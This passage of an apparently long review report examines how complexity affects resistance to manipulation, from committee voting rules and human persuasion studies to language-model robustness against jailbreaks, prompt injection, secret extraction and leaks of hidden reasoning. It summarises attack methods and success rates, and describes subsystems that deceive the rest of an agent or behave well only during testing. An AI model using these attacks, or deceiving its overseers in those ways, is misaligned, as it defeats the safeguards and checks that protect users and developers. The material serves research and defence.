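The test also leaves out an adversary who influences the members directly. Someone who wants the committee to swap pepperoni for mushroom can tell the pepperoni member that the mushroom pizza has pepperoni under the cheese. The member then approves a trade it would have vetoed, and repeated lies of this kind can lead the committee through a cycle of trades. Members with goals can also be bribed, unlike von Neumann's organs, which only pass on signals. A supplier can bribe a purchasing manager with a free holiday, without deceiving the manager, because the manager's interests differ from the company's.

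### Capturing members under different voting rules

As the nine-component example showed, a unanimity rule makes an agent harder to force into acting but easier to stop from acting. The following comparison extends this to other voting rules. It is this report's own derivation, not a published result.

Suppose an agent has n members with one vote each, and makes a change only if at least k vote for it. An adversary who wants a change that all the other members oppose must capture k members. An adversary who wants to block a change that all the others support must capture n − k + 1, which leaves only k − 1 votes in favour. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so if n is fixed, raising k by one means the adversary needs one more member to force a change and one fewer to block it. Adding members raises the total, and under majority rule the two numbers are equal if n is odd.

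Members may also differ in how hard they are to capture. The last two columns of the table give the total effort an adversary needs when an agent's five members take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of effort to capture. The adversary chooses the easiest members that suffice.

| Rule | Captures to force a change | Captures to block a change | Cost to force | Cost to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | n | 1 | 31 | 1 |
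| All but one must agree | n − 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Majority, n odd | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | 7 | 7 |
| Any one member can act | 1 | n | 1 | 31 |
| One dominant member decides | 1 | 1 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 |

When one member dominates, the size of the committee makes no difference. But if that member is the hardest to capture, the adversary needs 16 units, more than twice what it takes to capture a majority. Putting one well-defended member in charge can then be safer than a vote, provided the designer knows which member is hardest to capture.

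The best decision rule depends on whether wrongly acting or wrongly doing nothing would cause more harm. Unanimity suits a committee that approves large payments, because a blocked payment can usually wait. It would be a poor rule for guards deciding whether to raise the alarm, because a burglar could prevent the alarm by bribing just one of them.

These figures hold only if all the other members oppose the adversary, but some may favour the same outcome for their own reasons. If eight of nine members already want a change, the adversary has to win over only one, even under a unanimity rule. The figures also overstate the difficulty if members share a weakness, such as trusting the same false report, because the adversary can then win over several at once.

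Under majority rule, a trader can also pump the agent without capturing any member if the members' votes form a cycle, as Ann, Ben and Cat's did. The table doesn't show this weakness. Unanimity prevents such cycles but lets a single captured member block every change, which would take more captures under majority rule.

### When one subsystem outgrows the others

Even if every subagent has one vote, a subagent that can fool the others may in practice decide alone. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a design should be robust to relative scale, meaning that it should not depend on its subsystems staying about equally powerful.

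Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a deliberately crude agent made of two subsystems. One tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other tries to achieve the agent's goals, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the goal-seeking subsystem becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the other into believing the goals have been met than to meet them, since both look like success when judged by those beliefs. They also give a real example from machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, two neural networks train against each other, and if one gets too strong, training can fail because the other no longer has a useful signal to learn from.

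They discuss three ways that an agent can come to have parts that work against each other:

- **Subgoals.** An agent that builds houses may hand the stairs to a subsystem. If that subsystem cares only about stairs, it may produce excellent stairs that don't suit the house.
- **Pointers.** The subsystem can't carry the whole agent's goals with it, because its purpose is to make the problem smaller. It therefore works towards some measure of success, and may learn to convince the rest of the agent that it is succeeding instead of doing the job.
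- **Search.** A designer who doesn't know how to solve a problem may search through a large set of possible programs for one that scores well. The winner may itself be pursuing a goal, which only has to match the designer's goal on the cases the search checked. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced animals that want all sorts of other things.

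A subsystem with its own goal might also behave well during testing and change its behaviour later. Demski and Garrabrant show how hard this would be to rule out by testing. In their example, a designer wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If the designer can't understand the code, the only option is to watch the output. But some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0, and the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. In the worst case, no practical amount of testing is enough. This supports the case for small mechanisms that someone can read in full.

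Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents whose own parts undermine them, and they offer no theorem about manipulation by outsiders. But their argument suggests two ways such parts could help an adversary. The adversary could offer a subsystem something that it wants and the agent as a whole does not. And if one subsystem has become strong enough to mislead the rest, it dominates an agent that was designed to decide by vote, so the adversary needs to manipulate only that subsystem.

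### Do minds really contain subagents?

The case for subagents in people draws on how the brain chooses between actions. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a model in which different brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions. The strongest bid wins and suppresses the others. For example, someone eating in a restaurant keeps eating until a threat makes the bid to run away stronger than the bid to eat.

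In this account, some subagents act as "protectors". They form after bad experiences, and their bids carry enough weight to block a change that the rest of the mind favours. The post's example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people, so one protector makes him agree to everything. A second develops to keep him away from people who might ask for something, and a third makes him too exhausted to do what he has promised. Alone, the first protector would make Eric easy to exploit. The other two limit how much he can give away, but they do him great harm by isolating and exhausting him.

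The same post quotes *The Society of Mind*, where Marvin Minsky describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and keeping himself awake by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. In his terms, the part of him that wanted to work used anger to hold off sleep. He argued that no part can switch off another directly, because a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. His parts therefore had to influence each other indirectly, by imagining things. An outsider can influence them the same way, since a false rumour about the rival would probably have kept Minsky awake just as well.

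Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* treats companies, states and individual minds as agents composed of other agents. His test is whether attributing beliefs and goals to both the whole and its parts helps predict their behaviour. He thinks there is still no good mathematical theory of such systems. In the comments, he wrote that he expects the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to be about as well described in this way as a human mind.

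Another commenter replied that this would be a poor description of both. The commenter thought the idea of a mind made of many agents appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists, who have known about it since Minsky and mostly don't find it accurate. Modeling a mind that way is possible, in the commenter's view, but not very useful. The commenter expected future AI systems to have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but didn't expect "agents" to be a good description of them.

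Neither side cited an experiment that would settle the matter. The model of competing bids is compatible with both views, because a brain system can send a bid without having beliefs or plans. Wentworth said he would bet that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than a single one, but that is also a guess. By Kulveit's test, the dissenter wins unless attributing goals to the parts predicts something that a simpler description would not. Companies pass that test easily because their parts are people, but the evidence that individual minds pass it is much weaker.

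If the dissenter is right, the capture counts still apply to any agent that combines the outputs of several components by a fixed rule, because they depend on whether an adversary can influence the components separately, not on whether the components have goals. Wentworth's theorem also still holds, because it concerns the choices of the whole agent. A component without a goal can still come to dominate the others. The arguments about bribery, contracts and concealed aims would no longer apply, because they require components that have goals.

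## Human intelligence and resistance to persuasion

Psychologists can measure how easily a person changes their views without settling whether the mind contains subagents. Most of this research compares people who differ in intelligence, reasoning skill or education, so this section uses measured mental ability as a loose stand-in for internal complexity. People who do well on a reasoning test have the same brain systems as people who do badly, connected in much the same way, so comparing them can't tell us how easy it would be to manipulate a mind with a different design or many more parts.

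Honest persuasion isn't manipulation, so someone who rejects every message is closed-minded rather than robust to manipulation. The most useful evidence is about whether people can reject false messages and still accept true ones.

### Understanding a message and yielding to it

In the 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first attend to and understand a message (reception) and then accept it (yielding). As Chaiken (1980) described this tradition, the speaker, the message and the audience affect opinions only through these steps. Intelligence should make reception more likely and yielding less likely, because a more intelligent listener follows the argument more easily but also finds more flaws in it.

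Let x be a person's ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the person understands a message with probability x and, having understood it, yields with probability 1 − x. The probability of persuasion is then

x(1 − x),

which is zero at both ends of the scale and peaks at 0.25 when x is ½. A person at 0.1 and a person at 0.9 are equally hard to persuade, the first because the message is lost on them and the second because they see through it.

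The location of the peak depends on how hard the message is to follow. Suppose the probability of understanding is xᵐ, where a larger m means a harder message. The probability of persuasion is then xᵐ(1 − x), which peaks at x = m/(m + 1).

| Message | Ability 0.2 | Ability 0.5 | Ability 0.8 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (m = ¼) | 53% | 42% | 19% | 0.2 |
| Medium (m = 1) | 16% | 25% | 16% | 0.5 |
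| Hard (m = 4) | 0.1% | 3% | 8% | 0.8 |

The easy message works best on people of low ability, and the hard message works best on people of high ability. But the easy message persuades people at every level of ability more often than the hard one does, so an adversary who can simplify the message will do so. The hard message's peak at high ability matters for schemes that can't be simplified, such as a fraudulent investment in financial derivatives, which appeals only to people who know enough to follow the pitch.

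The curve also depends on how strongly ability reduces yielding. If the probability of yielding is 1 − x/2 instead of 1 − x, a message of medium difficulty becomes more persuasive as ability increases, across the whole scale. Because the model can fit a rise, a fall or a peak, testing it requires measuring understanding and yielding separately.

A 1992 meta-analysis by Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. For self-esteem, the other trait they reviewed, people in the middle were the easiest to influence. The result for intelligence is consistent with McGuire's model, which also predicts that susceptibility mostly falls as intelligence rises when the messages are easy to understand. But it counts against the idea that less intelligent people are generally safe from persuasion because they don't understand the arguments.

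Chaiken's work suggests another reason why intelligent people aren't safe from manipulation. She studied how people use simple rules, or heuristics, to decide what to believe. Someone who trusts experts can accept a conclusion without following the argument, so an adversary can persuade them by looking like an expert.

### Telling true news from false

Research on false news comes closer to studying manipulation, because it measures whether people accept claims they would be better off rejecting. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. About 68% of their 256,337 judgements were correct.

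Sultan and colleagues distinguished between discrimination, which is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and response bias, which is a general tendency to call headlines true or to call them false. A simple accuracy score combines the two. Someone who calls every headline false will never believe a false one but will also learn nothing from the true ones, much like the automaton that protects itself by ignoring its opponent.

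The table gives the estimated effects. Positive numbers mean better discrimination in the second column and a greater readiness to believe in the third. An asterisk marks effects that were not clearly different from zero. The familiarity figures come from a separate analysis of six experiments.

| Factor | Discrimination | Readiness to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Higher analytical thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
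| More education | 0.07* | 0.10 |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | 0.10* | 0.29 |
| Extra effect of political fit in analytical readers | 0.04* | 0.16 |
| Headline seems familiar | 0.16* | 1.03 |

The cognitive reflection test measures analytical thinking with short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did well on it were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, and somewhat more sceptical in general. More educated people were no better at telling them apart, and were slightly more inclined to believe headlines, whether true or false.

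Education gave no protection in *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* either. In a pooled sample of about 4,700 people from Ireland, Mexico, Spain, the UK and the USA, those with more education were very slightly more susceptible, although the effect was not clear in any single country. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a review, found that education and analytical thinking were associated with how people judged health claims, but the association varied with the claim and the setting, and no demographic group was consistently the most susceptible.

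Stopping to check an attractive answer seems to help. Schooling and general knowledge may do little for someone who doesn't stop. But Sultan and colleagues note that it is unclear what the cognitive reflection test measures, and the experiments didn't assign anyone to be more reflective, so reflective people may do better because of some other difference. The false headlines also came mainly from fact-checking organisations and weren't designed to fool a particular reader who was already on guard, so the experiments provide little evidence about resistance to an adaptive adversary.

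### Are able people more biased about politics?

Intelligence can help a person find the truth or defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this by asking about 1,100 American adults to interpret a table of invented results. Some participants saw results about a skin cream, and others saw results about a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

The table was easy to misread because the raw counts suggested the wrong answer. In a similar example, 225 of 300 people who used a cream got better, compared with 105 of 125 who didn't. The cream looks effective because more users recovered, but their recovery rate was lower, at 75% compared with 84% for non-users. People who were good with numbers got the right answer more often than others when the table was about the cream. When it was about the handgun ban, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics, and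 left and right were furthest apart among the most numerate.

One explanation is that people accept a first impression they like and check the figures only when they dislike it. Numerate people are better at finding the error when they check, so selective checking drives their conclusions further apart than those of less numerate people. If that is right, an adversary could exploit able people by giving them evidence that makes a first impression they like.

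Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Sultan and colleagues report that supporters blamed failed replications on small samples, but that studies with large, representative samples also failed to find the effect. Their own analysis found it (fourth row of the table above), but they advised caution because the effect was small and because researchers in this dispute measure different abilities under similar names. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at telling true from false, but were no more or less biased towards their own side.

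The evidence that reflective people are better at telling true headlines from false ones is much stronger than the evidence that they are more partisan. Even if both of Sultan's estimates are right, a reflective reader is probably still less likely than an unreflective one to believe a false headline that suits their politics, because better discrimination and greater scepticism outweigh the extra partisanship.

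### Undiscovered exploits and epistemic vigilance

Some writers on AI risk think differences in intelligence matter little because every human mind has weaknesses that its owner doesn't know about. The brain evolved piecemeal for surroundings very different from today's, so they expect it to contain many exploitable responses, much as old software contains many undiscovered bugs. An adversary can find these responses by trial and error, without a theory of the mind. For example, a social media company can try millions of combinations of posts on millions of people and keep whatever works.

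Their main example is the "clown attack", in which an adversary arranges for foolish or disreputable people to be the most visible supporters of an idea, so that others avoid it in order not to look like them. Those who make this argument illustrate it with public controversies rather than experiments. These examples are weak evidence that anyone does this deliberately, because ideas can also attract foolish supporters without anyone's help, and it is hard to tell which happened.

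Dan Sperber and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, arguing that humans have evolved ways of checking both who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already know. They reasoned that people gain a great deal from listening to each other, but only if they aren't misled too often. One of them, Hugo Mercier, argued in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that most propaganda, advertising and political campaigning changes few minds.

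Mercier also compared human communication to the diet of an omnivore. An animal that will eat almost anything needs to be better at detecting poison than one that eats only one kind of leaf. Similarly, he thinks human minds became more careful about messages as they became open to more kinds of them. If the more sophisticated mental machinery is disabled, he expects people to become stubborn rather than gullible. This argument bears more directly on complexity than comparisons between clever and less clever people do, but it is a theory about evolution, and no experiment can compare us with the simpler minds we evolved from.

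Experiments give some support to each side. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see the source, as one would expect if people check who is speaking. But they were also much more likely to believe a headline that seemed familiar, whether it was true or false, and an adversary can make a claim familiar by repeating it. Sultan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this effect appeared at all levels of cognitive ability.

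An adversary can also exploit the checks themselves. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites research in which conservatives and liberals each rated false claims from their own side's sources as more accurate than the other group did. Each group found its own side's sources more credible. An adversary can therefore get a false claim past the check by posing as a member of the group, or use a clown attack to make the check reject a true claim. The clown attack is another case of an adversary getting what it wants by triggering a veto.

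Knowing that someone is about to persuade you doesn't always help you resist. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe how a warning can prompt people to defend their views, but can also make them agree in advance to avoid the embarrassment of being persuaded. Similarly, the students in the long extortion game gave in more when they knew their opponent was a fixed program.

Sperber and Mercier's account better explains why most attempts at mass persuasion achieve little, but it doesn't rule out rare inputs that work extremely well. The strongest claims about hidden exploits remain unproven, because no one has yet been shown to have found inputs powerful enough to steer most people against their own interests.

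### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

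The expert debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
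| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

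The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more claims persuaded more. This fits well with the explanation that the number of claims drives persuasion, but the restriction changed both length and speed, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims.

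In McGuire's terms, the AI systems gave people more to take in without making them much more suspicious. Participants were poor at checking what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt the persuader had lied (0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This fits poorly with the theory of epistemic vigilance, although people in a timed online chat can't easily look things up or ask a friend.

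Such an adversary may also not need a detailed model of its target. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a large set of experiments which found that the amount of factual detail mattered most and that tailoring messages to the individual added little. Another study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, so the question is open. If tailoring does add little, being hard to predict won't protect anyone much.

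The effects extended to donations. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of this influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and got new ratings from 2,782 people in the opinion experiments. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Mercier could reasonably count this in his favour. But a temporary effect may be enough for an adversary who needs only a single vote, payment or password.

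Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 participant characteristics. Two made a clear difference. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the policy and among those who knew less about the issue. The lead was 7.0 points for people a quarter of the way up the knowledge scale and 5.4 points for those three-quarters of the way up.

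These comparisons don't measure whether able or educated people were harder to persuade. Suppose AI moved less knowledgeable people by 13 points and humans moved them by 6, giving AI a lead of 7 points. Among more knowledgeable people, AI's lead would shrink to 5.4 points if AI moved them by 11.4 and humans still moved them by 6, which would mean that knowledge protected them. The lead would also shrink to 5.4 if AI still moved them by 13 and humans moved them by 7.6, which would mean that they were easier to persuade.

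## One AI model given more size or more thinking time

AI developers can do something like giving a person a larger brain and testing them again, which psychologists can't do. They train models of one design at several sizes, and they can let the same model reason briefly or at length before it answers. Size and thinking time are different kinds of complexity. Size is the number of parameters in the model. Thinking time, also called inference-time compute, is the computation the model spends on reasoning. Researchers often count it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

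### Why a smooth model has to be large

Suppose a model learns from n examples, each pairing an input with a correct output. Each input consists of d numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture. Fitting the examples generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that for many kinds of data, fitting the examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters.

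Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. An adversary has to change the input by at least 1/L to move the output by 1. If L is small, a slight change to the input can't have a large effect, even if an adversary chooses it.

Real data contain noise, so even the best possible prediction has some average squared error, σ². A model whose error on its training examples is lower than this by an amount ε has memorised some of the noise. The law of robustness says that, with high probability, every such model with p parameters has

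L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The table gives the square root for 60,000 pictures of 784 dots each, the size of a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6 million | 2.8 |
| 47 million | 1 |

The smallest of these models can fit the pictures, but its output must change very steeply somewhere. These steep places may be rare. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit its data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small, so random testing could easily miss the places an adversary would look for.

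The proof resembles Ben-Porath's argument about predictors with too few states. In a space with many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere if the data are spread out in a way called isoperimetry. If the correct outputs are random, half of them +1 and half −1, a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) functions that differ enough to matter. So the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

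Roughly nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit to exist, since a model of that size can store every example and put a smooth bump around each. But training may not find that fit, so the law sets a minimum size for a robust model and doesn't guarantee that a large model is robust. Developers can avoid the minimum by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise, but not by compressing a large model into a small one, because the law applies to the small model too.

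The factor of d depends on the assumption about how the data are spread out. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for data in general, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension of the law from squared error to the error measures developers commonly use for classification.

Bubeck and Sellke also suggested, as a rough estimate, that a robust model of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest networks trained for robustness on it at the time had about a billion. They called this kind of reasoning highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective number of dimensions in a photograph.

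### Larger language models are not reliably harder to fool

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to sort texts, for example into spam and ordinary email, then used an automated attack to search for extra text that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model could not look vulnerable just because it was bad at the task.

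The effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. In the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. For Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat in two tasks and had no clear benefit in the other two.

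Size helped consistently in only one test, which measured whether the models refused harmful requests. Those models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. To test this kind of learning, they used adversarial training, repeatedly attacking models and training them on the attacked texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate in several tasks had fallen from over 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each round used more.

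This training worked best against attacks like those the models had trained on, in which the hostile text always came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues tested the models with the hostile text slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their robustness and the small ones kept less. When the text came at the beginning, no model kept much, whatever its size.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they tested, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. But none of the tested models had reached that point, and the results cover only one method of defence.

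Greater size can also make a model more vulnerable. Howe and colleagues cite research on attacks that fill a long input with examples of bad behaviour for the model to imitate. These attacks often work better on larger models, which can read longer inputs and learn more from the examples.

### The price of breaking a larger model

Making an attack require more computation helps a defender even if the attack eventually succeeds. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it takes to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with three attacks. One uses the model's internal numbers to search for hostile text, another has a second AI model repeatedly reword the request, and the third uses ready-made templates.

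| Attack | Measure | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with internal access | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | 20 | 174 | 400 |
| | Success within ten attempts | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewording by another model | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| | Success within ten attempts | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success | 8 | 13 | 23 |
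| | Success within ten attempts | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The search's success rate fell by 26 percentage points between model sizes, while the rates for the two attacks that use fewer resources stayed similar. Ehghaghi and colleagues' statement at one point that success rates remained similar across sizes is therefore true only of those two attacks. The drop would hardly matter to an adversary who can choose between the attacks, because rewording still works 97% of the time on the largest model with a tenth of the resources the search needs.

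The 20-fold rise in the computation needed for the search also makes the larger model look harder to fool than it is. Each query to a model with 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much computation, so most of the rise probably comes from the computation per query rather than the number of queries. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen2.5 took similar numbers of rounds at every size, although attacks on larger Pythia models took more. The defender also needs the extra computation every time an ordinary customer uses the larger model.

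Training made a bigger difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of one model, each with 8 billion parameters, from different stages of its development. The template attack succeeded every time against the raw model, but only 50% of the time after the model was trained on examples of good answers. The success rate rose to 67% and then 90% after the next two stages of training. In the last stage, developers reward the model for answers that a program can check, which may make it less likely to refuse.

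Safety training can also strengthen a model against one attack and weaken it against another. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it cut the success rate of the rewording attack from 98% to 75% but raised the success rate of the search attack from 36% to 67%.

An adversary can also develop hostile texts on a small model and then use them against a large one. Texts that worked on the smallest Qwen2.5 model also worked on a newer model 16 times its size, but the success rate levelled off at 15%, however much computation went into finding them.

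Most of these models are small by commercial standards, and Ehghaghi and colleagues list larger models, including the leading commercial ones, as still to be tested. A newer commercial model may resist hostile instructions better than its predecessor, but that alone wouldn't show size was the reason, because developers usually change the training at the same time.

### Longer reasoning

The evidence for thinking time is more encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. Neither model had special training against these attacks.

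In one set of tests, the model received an arithmetic problem and a block of text it was instructed to ignore. An adversary wrote the block to try to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. For any given amount of effort by the adversary, the success rate of these attacks tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of prompt injection, where the hostile instructions were on a web page that the model had to read to answer a question. With enough reasoning, the rate fell to zero in most versions of this test.

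A little reasoning sometimes made a model easier to manipulate. When the adversary tried to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by 7, the attack failed against a model that barely reasoned, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then failed again with still more reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think a model with very little time to reason can't work out what the adversary wants. McGuire's theory of persuasion predicts the same pattern in people, because a listener has to understand a message before it can mislead them.

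Longer reasoning also failed to help, or helped less, in several cases:

- **Ambiguous rules.** If a rule forbids helping with illegal acts, an adversary can often reword a request until it's no longer clear that answering would break the rule. More reasoning did not stop this. Zaremba and colleagues blame the unclear rules and the way they scored the answers rather than the models' reasoning.
- **Direct access to the model's internal numbers.** An adversary who could replace part of the input with any numbers they liked, instead of ordinary text, succeeded nearly every time. Companies that sell access to a model do not normally allow this.
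- **Attacks that cut reasoning short.** An adversary could get o1-mini to think less and then take advantage of its haste, though o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer can watch for this, because the reasoning becomes unusually short.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases. Some of these models seemed to be stuck in a loop.

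Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how long it was reasoning. The table shows how many attempts they needed on average, and how often prompts that worked at one setting also worked at another.

| | Shortest reasoning | Second setting | Third setting | Fourth setting | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
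| Success of prompts found at other settings | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 9% chance of success at the shortest setting and a 4% chance at the longest. This is a much smaller improvement than in the arithmetic tests. The testers adapted their attempts, and the rules they were trying to break were less precise than an instruction to ignore a block of text. Someone who made a few dozen attempts would probably still succeed.

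Zaremba and colleagues contrast their results with the record of larger models, which have become much more capable but not much more robust. They cite a study in which models trained with more computation were less robust in tests with harmful requests. One likely reason for the difference is that extra reasoning gives the model a chance to compare the hostile text with its instructions before it answers. This helps only if the model knows the rules and can tell its instructions from the material it is reading.

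### When the adversary can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users, but many open models show theirs. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models while varying the limit on their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. It scored the models' final answers and their reasoning separately.

Judged by their final answers, most of the models became more robust with longer reasoning, much like OpenAI's. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also got better at keeping a secret key from users who tried to extract it, succeeding about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests.

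The second score counted a failure if hostile or forbidden content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, every kind of robustness declined as reasoning got longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%, and its robustness to secret extraction fell by roughly 60 percentage points. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 points.

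Wu and colleagues explain the decline with a simple probability argument. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that this happens within L tokens (L is a length here, not a Lipschitz constant) is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

The table shows the result when p is one in 10,000.

| Tokens of visible reasoning | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
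| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
| 16,000 | 80% |

When any step can cause a failure, each additional step adds risk, as did each of the nine employees who could wire money alone. When only the final answer counts, additional steps can make the model safer because a later step can correct an earlier one. Even if the reasoning is the same in both cases, an adversary can do more harm when every step is visible.

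The formula assumes that the risk per token never falls below p, which may not be true of real reasoning. If R1-Qwen-14B's 10% failure rate at 100 tokens reflected a constant risk, the model would have failed more than 98% of the time by 4,000 tokens. The actual failure rate seems to have risen more slowly, perhaps because most of the risk comes early, when the model first considers the hostile text.

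How much the second score matters depends on what the adversary wants. If they want a secret key or dangerous instructions, finding them in the reasoning is as good as finding them in the answer. But someone who hides a command in a document usually wants the model to obey it, and gains little if the model only discusses the command before rejecting it. For this reason, Wu and colleagues call the prompt-injection result, the largest drop they report, less of a practical concern.

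Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the problem. Some models can act while they reason, such as by looking something up or sending a request to another program, and these actions have effects even if nobody sees the reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting open models write commands in the middle of their reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which one model avoided unsafe commands fell from 100% to about 87%. The models couldn't actually carry out the commands, so this evidence is preliminary.

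Adversaries can also extract reasoning that a developer has tried to hide. In a public contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Such a leak matters less than the leak of an automaton's whole list of moves, which lets an adversary predict everything the automaton will do. A model's reasoning about one request gives only hints about how it will handle the next.

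### Thinking helps hardened models most

Longer reasoning did much less to protect OpenAI's models from altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that it reduced the success rate of one set of altered images from 46% to only 39%. They suggest that reasoning can't correct for an attack that has already distorted the model's view of the input.

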